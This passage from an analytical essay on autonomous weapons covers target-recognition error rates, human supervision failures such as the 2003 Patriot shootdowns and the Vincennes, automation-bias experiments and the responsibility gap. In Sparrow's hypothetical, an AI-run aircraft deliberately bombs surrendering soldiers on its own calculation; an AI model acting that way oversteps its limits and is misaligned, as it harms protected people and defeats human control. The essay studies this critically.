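Suppose a system flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. These error rates are low, but the share of flagged people who are civilians also depends on the mix of people in the area, as with the tanks and civilian trucks earlier. The table shows the results for 10,000 people.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
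|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

In a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter, a weapon that attacked everyone it flagged would kill more civilians than fighters. Such an attack would almost certainly be indiscriminate and unlawful. In a nearly evacuated district where half the people are fighters, about 1 per cent of the people the same weapon flagged would be civilians. The law sets no maximum percentage, so an attack there could be lawful if the commander had taken the required precautions and the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

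The system would have to flag only about one civilian in 2,000, instead of one in 100, to bring civilians down to 5 per cent of the people it flags in the town. Proving this would also be hard. Even a trial in which it flagged no civilians would need to include about 6,000 of them to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is that low. Those civilians would also have to resemble the ones in the town and be seen in similar light and weather.

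Longer observation can make this worse, because a drone that circles over the same people scans each of them many times. If every scan carried an independent 1 per cent chance of error, a civilian scanned fifty times would have about a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the software would tend to keep misreading the same few people, such as farmers carrying long tools. Designers can require several matches before an attack, which helps against random errors but not against a farmer who looks like a fighter in every frame.

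The same arithmetic may explain two conflicting accounts of Maven's early use. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* put its accuracy at about 80 per cent after a week of combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time. These could both be true if the software found 80 per cent of the real people and vehicles but also marked many rocks and bushes, which are far more common. However, it is unclear what the 80 per cent measured. Published hit rates from Ukraine are similarly incomplete, since they rarely include what else a drone might have hit.

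### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that a narrow system could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. He expects such machines to eventually behave better than people do, though not perfectly. In his view, a robot can wait for more certainty before firing because it has no life to protect, and it won't act out of fear or revenge. It can also combine information from several sensors quickly, without the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts an earlier judgment. Arkin proposed adding an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack its rules forbid.

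His evidence about soldiers came largely from an American army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to do so.

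Some people who worked on Maven make similar claims. Kraus describes a team member who had seen American forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011 and believed "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Another blamed delays to the project for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the American withdrawal. Either could be right about his case, but nobody can rerun the events to check.

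The survey shows that soldiers often behave badly, but not that machines would behave better. No army appears to have published field data comparing wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons and by soldiers against similar targets. Much of the conduct in the survey also falls short of killing, and a missile that would not kick a prisoner might still hit the wrong house.

Arkin's point about fear is a good argument for taking people out of danger, which remotely piloted drones already do. A pilot twenty kilometres away can also hold fire without risking that the person on his screen will kill him. He can still feel anger, or fear for comrades on the ground, so autonomy might add some benefit, though less than a comparison with a frightened infantryman suggests.

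A more basic weakness of the ethical governor is that a rule against attacking civilians only works if the software can identify them. If the recognition software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will approve the attack. Arkin's case is therefore most convincing for warships and radars, where recognition is easiest, but the behaviour he wants to prevent is mostly violence against people.

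It may also be fairer to compare the machine with a person who uses the same software. In the town with 100 fighters, the software flags 95 fighters and 99 civilians. Suppose a person checks each one and rejects 80 per cent of the civilians, but also 5 per cent of the fighters. About 90 fighters and 20 civilians remain, so the share of civilians among the targets falls from 51 to 18 per cent, which is still terrible. These figures are invented. The benefit disappears if the person accepts whatever the software proposes.

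A machine that killed fewer civilians per strike could still kill more in total because, as Kraus notes, more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

### Does proportionality need general intelligence?

Narrow software can do parts of the proportionality calculation, such as counting the people it detects near a tank and estimating how many a blast would reach. It can't work out the military value of destroying the tank, because that depends on the army's plan and on events elsewhere in the battle. There is also no agreed unit for comparing a tank with a child's life. Making that judgement for each attack, whatever the situation, would probably require something much closer to general intelligence, and it is disputed whether even that would be enough.

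But the law does not require the weapon itself to weigh harm against gain. The rule concerns the harm and gain an attacker expects, so a commander can weigh them before launch and then limit the area, time and type of target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons largely on this ground, and Wood and colleagues similarly think that weapons kept within tight limits mainly raise questions of reliability. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that simple, fixed target profiles help an operator understand what might trigger an attack.

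The choice of area does much of the work. Suppose a drone's explosion kills anyone within ten metres, and civilians are scattered at random with a density of $\rho$ people per square kilometre. The expected number of bystanders killed in each strike is

$$\rho \pi r^2 \quad \text{with } r = 0.01 \text{ km}$$

In farmland with two people per square kilometre, there would be about one bystander for every 1,600 strikes. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, there would be about three for every two strikes. People gather on roads and in buildings, so the real figures could be much higher or lower. Even so, a commander can reasonably conclude that almost any strike on a tank in the farmland would be proportionate, so the drone would not have to assess proportionality itself.

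A time limit matters because the commander's information becomes outdated. If a group of civilians has a 5 per cent chance of entering the area each hour, the chance is about 3 per cent over a forty-minute mission but 71 per cent over a day. Limiting the type of target also helps, since destroying a missile launcher usually justifies more risk to civilians than killing one soldier.

Engineers could add a cautious rule, for instance that the drone breaks off if it sees more than two people near the target. Counting people is much easier than judging whether a target is lawful. The drone would abandon some lawful attacks, and the law permits that, but it would fail to count people indoors. An enemy could also exploit the rule by parking tanks beside civilians.

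Limits set before an attack can't cover every change that happens during it. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to stop a tank brigade from reaching a bridge, and the enemy surrenders the bridge ten minutes later. The tanks still match the target profile, but destroying them may bring much less military gain, so a level of harm to a nearby family that was acceptable at launch may have become excessive. The treaty requires attackers to cancel an attack when this becomes apparent, but it may not become apparent to anyone if nobody is watching and the drones have no radio link.

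Attackers also have a separate duty to check targets. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, stresses that they must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect a target. If a drone could send a picture to an operator and wait ten seconds for an answer, it is hard to argue that human verification was not feasible. That is easier to argue if the enemy is jamming the link, though the commander could sometimes choose another weapon or wait.

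Limits set in advance therefore seem sufficient for short missions against military equipment in places with few civilians. They seem far less adequate for attacks on people in a town, where someone may put down a rifle or walk into a house full of children after the drone has been launched. Limits on area and time could not account for such changes unless they excluded the town altogether.

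## Does a human supervisor correct the machine's errors?

A person watching the tank-hunting drones could call them off when the enemy surrendered the bridge, if the drones still had a radio link. Many governments and campaigners see a human supervisor as the main safeguard against a weapon's mistakes. Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades, and their record suggests that this safeguard is less reliable than it sounds.

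### Three ways to divide the decision

Military writers describe the arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | The weapon holds its fire |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | The weapon fires |
| Out of the loop | Sets the limits and starts the weapon | The weapon fires, and nobody can stop it |

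The same weapon can often operate in more than one mode. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Someone who approves attacks needs time to look at each target, information beyond the machine's classification of it, and the authority to refuse. An operator who expects punishment for letting a real missile through, but none for shooting at a false one, will tend to approve. Someone on the loop needs all this, plus a working link to the weapon and the ability to stay alert for hours when there is nothing to decide. With nobody in or on the loop, the only human control is the limits the commander sets before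 launch.

Supervisors also need enough time to check each target. If 200 armed drones each find two targets an hour, a single supervisor has nine seconds for each target, and a three-minute check of each would take 20 people working without a break. If there are too few supervisors, attacks go ahead unchecked when the drones can fire unless someone intervenes. When each attack needs a person's approval, targets wait and some escape, which gives commanders a reason to demand faster approvals.

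### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched, so by this account people approved the attack.

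The crew could check very little. The system had sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no answer. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider air traffic picture and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

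The missing reply was also one of the reasons the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they treated it as confirmation. Waiting might have been a better check, because the ministry thinks the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

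The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also criticised the training, which taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired within their rules and in what they believed was self-defence.

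After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

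Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. The safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado was shot down depended on one person remembering what a switch would do.

Patriot's rate of wrongful attacks was high per engagement but low per friendly flight. It engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a body that advises the Pentagon. The two friendly aircraft it shot down made up 18 per cent of all engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly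 aircraft for every 20,000 flights. When real targets are rare, as in the town with few fighters, even a tiny rate of false alarms makes a large share of attacks wrongful. A crew that knew how rare real targets were would have had good reason to doubt the display, but its training had concentrated on recognising threats and had covered little about spotting false alarms.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, but Hawley is less sure that people can provide it. He warned the army about such accidents in 1992, and says it then reduced its crews' training and experience. According to an army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air. An American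 general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very bad at such work, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

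Tighter control can also weaken missile defence. After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, so it is unknown how many people the new rule would have left unprotected. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm anyone trying to approve each shot.

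### The USS Vincennes

A supervisor can also reject correct information from the machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this identification with their own mistaken judgement.

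Simply telling operators to be more sceptical of the computer does little good. Greater scepticism might have saved the Tornado, but more trust would probably have saved the airliner. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and its displays have to help them recognise this.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents to the way the American military buys software. Contractors often write it with little input from the people who will use it, and operators try it only when it is too late to change the basic design. The resulting display can be confusing, so a frightened crew may misread data that is correct inside the computer. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army has a weapon in service. If so, blaming the operator will prevent few accidents.

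Accident inquiries are a biased sample, though. When a supervisor stops a wrongful launch, there is no wreckage and usually no published report. Hawley mentions anecdotes about near misses with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have counted how often crews prevented a wrongful launch. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know when the machine's advice is wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

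Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures with partly or fully hidden features, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had undergone extensive testing.

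People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI until they learn enough to see its limits.

The curve is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much, because changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance may be wise to take advice.

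Kahn and colleagues measured more directly how often people accept wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the survey group in 18.2 per cent.

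The cadets also switched more often when they read that the source of advice had been extensively tested, while this information made little difference to the comparison group. Military training may therefore help people decide when to trust a machine, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had answered three years earlier. The two groups failed to follow correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45 per cent of trials. That may reflect confidence in their own first answer as much as distrust of AI.

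Operators supervising real weapons would probably make more errors than the cadets did. The cadets were not serving operators, and they gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. An operator who sees a red box labelled "tank" has not first formed an independent judgement. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about as often as it was right, whereas operators in the field may see hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

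A better machine could therefore produce worse results by making its supervisor less careful. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 per cent of its proposals and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors. Then 2 per cent of all proposals lead to wrong attacks. If a better system is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but the supervisor comes to trust it and catches just 20 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 2.4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why testing the software alone can't predict how well a supervised weapon will perform.

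### Lavender and approval in seconds

The best-known alleged case of people approving a machine's targets with little review involves Lavender, an Israeli scoring system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. According to the article, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that about 10 per cent were wrong.

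The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviews took only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records of who approved what, and how quickly. But a commander who accepts a low level of confidence will get more wrong names on the list, and even a slower review may miss many of them if it relies on the same intelligence as the software.

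If Abraham's figures are right, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 90 times as long. A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would not save a man the software had mistaken for a fighter.

Let $e$ be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $r$ the share of correct targets that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of approved targets that are wrong is

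$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

With $e = 0.1$, a hurried reviewer who catches 5 per cent of the errors and rejects no correct targets leaves 9.5 per cent of the approved targets wrong, so the army attacks almost the same people as it would without any review. The careful reviewer from the earlier town example, with $c = 0.8$ and $r = 0.05$, would reduce this to 2.3 per cent.

Human approval may still differ from autonomy in other ways. Someone has to be there to press the button, which limits the pace, and that person can refuse to continue if the target list starts to look absurd. There may also be time between the approval and the strike for someone else to notice a mistake. These protections depend on people having the time and permission to use them.

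Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps used the military's Maven software to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly helped commanders get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Software can save time on finding and copying data, so this speed doesn't prove that anyone rushed the final decision. But if a hundredth as many people handle the same number of targets, far fewer people have a chance to spot a mistake. People under pressure may also prefer acting to doing nothing, which Wood and colleagues list among the common objections to decision-support systems.

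### The same fault in every copy

Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for CNAS, that we should consider how much damage an autonomous weapon could do after it goes wrong and before a person regains control. Weapons that run the same faulty software could all keep attacking in error until someone stopped them or they ran out of ammunition.

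If $n$ weapons each make $a$ attacks an hour, a share $e$ of the attacks is wrongful, and people take $t$ hours to notice and stop them, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

$$n \times a \times e \times t$$

With 200 weapons, two attacks an hour each, 5 per cent of them wrong and three hours to notice, 60 attacks are wrongful. A single weapon would make 0.3. (Explosive drones destroy themselves in their first attack, so these would have to be guns, or drones that drop bombs and return.)

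That difference comes from the number of weapons alone. Two hundred soldiers who attacked equally often and were wrong equally often would also make 60 wrongful attacks. Shared software changes how the errors are distributed. If each of the 1,200 attacks a day had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the daily total would nearly always fall between about 40 and 80. Suppose instead that the software works perfectly except in an unusual light that occurs on one day in twenty, when every attack goes wrong. The average is still 60 a day, but all the wrongful attacks happen on the days with that light, 1,200 at a time. An army could test such weapons for two weeks and quite easily miss the fault.

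Errors can be easier to notice when many weapons are in use. In the original example, the 200 weapons make a wrongful attack every three minutes on average, while a single weapon makes one every ten hours. But somebody has to collect the reports and see the pattern, and nobody may report vehicles wrecked behind enemy lines. An automatic cut-off after 40 minutes would reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks from 60 to about 13, but only if people examined the results before starting the weapons again.

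People can also know about a fault without fixing it. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Ding recounts that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but nobody prioritized the update because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

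One correction to shared software can repair every copy before the next battle, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one at a time. But the correction can't reach weapons that are already in the air without a communications link.

### What the proposed standards require

The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre divided the concept into three requirements: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible.

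These requirements exclude an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but they don't specify how much an operator must know or whether someone must approve each target. The commander who sends drones to destroy tanks in empty farmland for 40 minutes approves no individual target, but may understand the likely results better than the Patriot crew understood theirs. Many people would say the commander has meaningful control and the crew did not. Others would insist that a person has to choose each target. A very strict version of these requirements would also rule out much ordinary artillery fire, since gunners often can't see who is at the coordinates they are shelling.

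The Pentagon's directive is looser, requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats say the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of fighting and even the function within one weapon. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But it also means the phrase by itself forbids no particular arrangement, and a person can satisfy it by making a judgement before launch and none afterwards.

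American air-defence systems such as Patriot have long had to operate under "positive human control", a term that Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. He says developers and commanders claimed to meet the requirement even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a similar complaint about labels such as "human in the loop", and want rules based on how a system behaves in use.

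An army could test supervision by adding known false targets to those that operators review in exercises and counting how many they reject. If they approved 90 out of 100, the human check would be close to a formality. The operators would need a realistic workload and could not know when they were being tested, because people look harder when they expect a trick. The false targets would also need to resemble the machine's real mistakes, which an army may not discover until a war.

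## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly?

When an attack wrongly kills people, their relatives and the courts usually look for someone to hold responsible. Some philosophers think that with autonomous weapons there could be no such person, a problem they call the responsibility gap. Human Rights Watch and two other groups listed "erosion of accountability" among their concerns when they called for a treaty in November 2026.

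### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the argument its best-known form. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
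2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it makes choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because his order did not determine what it did.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Armies therefore may not use such machines.

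Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the people killed. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. He also argues, more practically, that courts can't enforce the laws of war without somebody to prosecute. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

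Sparrow thinks it would be unfair for an army to always hold commanders responsible for what the machine does, because officers might go to prison for choices they did not control. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible themselves.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they committed. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent. If Simpson and Müller are right, people who give weapons to a half-competent machine remain responsible for what it does, even if its choices are partly its own.

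### Does the argument reach narrow weapons?

Unlike a drone that matches shapes, the aircraft in Sparrow's argument has something like beliefs and values, and can revise them. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical questions. His examples of existing autonomous weapons include a cruise missile that could choose a target after reaching the target area and a munition that found tanks by their sound. But he concludes that existing weapons are comparable to long-range artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. By his own account, then, his argument seems not to apply to a narrow weapon with fixed limits.

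Machine learning makes responsibility less clear. If software learns from pictures and then stays fixed, testers can measure how often it fails. If it keeps learning during a war, it may no longer behave as it did in the tests, so people are less able to foresee what the weapon will do. But somebody decided to leave the learning switched on, and an army can forbid that.

Even if a weapon's software does not change after deployment, its engineers may know that it mistakes one bus in 500 for an armoured vehicle without being able to predict which one. Such errors are more like the scatter of artillery shells than a soldier's decision, but gunners usually understand their scatter far better than engineers understand a classifier's errors. A classifier can fail on a whole type of vehicle that nobody thought to test.

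One part of Sparrow's argument may still apply to simple weapons. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Mines have no intelligence, so this objection doesn't depend on a weapon being intelligent. It is most convincing against weapons that lie among civilians for years. A commander who sends drones against armoured vehicles in one area for forty minutes has decided much more about who will die than one who lays mines. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will, as this commander seems to do.

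### The school bus

Suppose a loitering munition, set to attack armoured vehicles, destroys a school bus because its software classified the bus as a troop carrier. Who is to blame depends on what the maker knew, what the tests showed and what the commander authorised.

| What investigators find | Who is most to blame |
|---|---|
| The maker knew the software often misread buses at dusk, and hid it | The managers who hid it, and engineers who helped |
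| The maker disclosed the fault, but the ministry approved the weapon for dusk anyway | The officials who approved it |
| The manual forbade use at dusk, and the commander ignored it | The commander |
| The commander knew that a school bus used the road at that hour | The commander, even if the software was as good as promised |
| A technician lowered the threshold for an attack without permission | The technician, and perhaps whoever left the setting unlocked |
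| Everybody followed sound procedures, and the error was very rare | Possibly nobody |

The drone itself cannot plausibly be held responsible. It was destroyed along with the bus, and destroying other drones of its type might prevent another mistake but would not punish anything.

A test report that lists no faults doesn't by itself establish that the weapon is safe or that the testers were careful. If the software misreads one bus in 500 at dusk, testers who show it 300 buses at dusk have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and could then honestly report that they found no fault. Testers who never showed it a bus could report the same, but they would have been negligent if they knew the army meant to use the weapon near roads.

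Sparrow thinks a maker who discloses a limitation passes responsibility to the people who use the weapon anyway. That seems fair if the warning is specific enough to act on, such as how often the weapon misidentifies buses at dusk. A commander learns almost nothing from a general warning that the weapon may sometimes hit the wrong target, so that kind of warning should not clear the maker of responsibility.

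### Answering for a risk

The commander might say that he never chose the bus. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts this but argues that it does not excuse him. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. The commander controlled whether a weapon that might hit a bus was in the air, but not whether it hit this bus, because in a similar situation the drone might have found a tank or nothing at all.

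Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough for responsibility. He imagines a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible for the death.

Unlike the commander, that killer wants someone to die, so Himmelreich adds a case in which the person in charge means well. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head has to explain why and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. Likewise, the commander always has to answer for launching the drones, but whether he deserves blame depends on the evidence he had and the duties of his post.

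This is a good reply to the claim that commanders lack control, but responsibility usually also requires knowledge, which Himmelreich treats separately. A commander who never asked about the error rate is to blame for his ignorance, but one who asked and got a confident but wrong answer from the ministry looks innocent. Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about using the weapon. If headquarters ordered this officer to launch, much of the responsibility belongs to headquarters.

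Senior people may even have known more about the overall danger than the officers who ordered individual missions. Suppose each mission has a one in 500 chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. An officer who orders one mission can reasonably expect that it won't happen, but a minister who approves 1,000 missions should expect about two such strikes, even without knowing where they will happen. The chance of at least one is 86 per cent.

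A commander may have to answer for rejecting the drones too. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the moral burden must stay with the people who decide whether to use force, but that they can also have "dirty hands" if they refuse AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. A commander who shelled the road instead would have to justify that choice if shelling was likely to kill more civilians than the drones.

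### Can a wrongful death be nobody's fault?

Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon can kill wrongly without anyone being to blame, and that this need not rule the weapon out. They draw an analogy with a bridge, which an engineer builds to a required standard, an official inspects, and drivers use within a weight limit. If the bridge collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over it when the limit is five tons, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, and building for such floods would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

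They divide the blame for autonomous weapons in a similar way. Public authorities must set a standard of reliability, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions the standard covers. The weapon may still kill wrongly in ways the standard did not require anyone to prevent. Even then, someone may owe the families compensation, as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a rare side effect of a useful drug.

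Under the standard, civilians must face less risk from a force that includes the weapons than from an all-human one, and the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller compare this to a dam above a village. The dam might burst, but the villagers have no good objection to it if they are less likely to drown than before it was built. They think some weapons could meet both conditions, such as those that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery in a defined area.

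This would be hard to check in the school bus case. Suppose the standard allows one destroyed civilian vehicle per 1,000 attacks. A weapon that just met the standard would still destroy two or more in about a quarter of all series of 1,000 attacks. It would destroy five or more in fewer than one series in 200, so that many would be strong evidence of a fault. Investigators therefore need the record of every attack, which an army may not release or even have.

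Their conditions are also stricter than they may look. If an operator with a working radio link could have recognised the bus, the risk was not as low as it could have been. A weapon that is safer per strike could also fail the first condition if the army strikes more often. Without field data comparing the weapons with human forces, the argument does not yet justify using any particular weapon.

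### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to accept responsibility for whatever the weapons do. A defence minister might do so before the army uses them. The families of people wrongly killed would at least know who was responsible, and the minister would have a reason to ask hard questions about how the weapons were tested.

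Such a promise means little if nothing happens to the minister afterwards. It would mean more if he understood how the weapon fails, was free to refuse it, and accepted the blame personally instead of as a formality of his office. Even then, he would be accepting a risk only to his own career, and the children on the bus never agreed to have their lives put at risk. Willingness to take the blame is a reasonable condition for using a weapon that might kill wrongly, but it can't make the use permissible.

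### What the law can do

International law treats the responsibility of states separately from the guilt of individuals. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A victim's family would not have to prove which officer or engineer was at fault. But someone would still have to show that the strike broke the law, and a strike that resulted from an honest, reasonable mistake may not have. Foreign victims can also rarely sue a state for what its army did in a war.

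The USS Vincennes case shows both the use and the limits of these rules. In 1992, an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit that relatives of people killed on Flight 655 had brought against the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

Convicting an individual is harder because the treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who thought there was a one in 500 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle does not meet that test. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough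 for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a commander who knew the software misread buses and launched the weapon at the hour the school bus ran might be guilty. National courts can sometimes also punish negligence, for example as manslaughter or neglect of duty.

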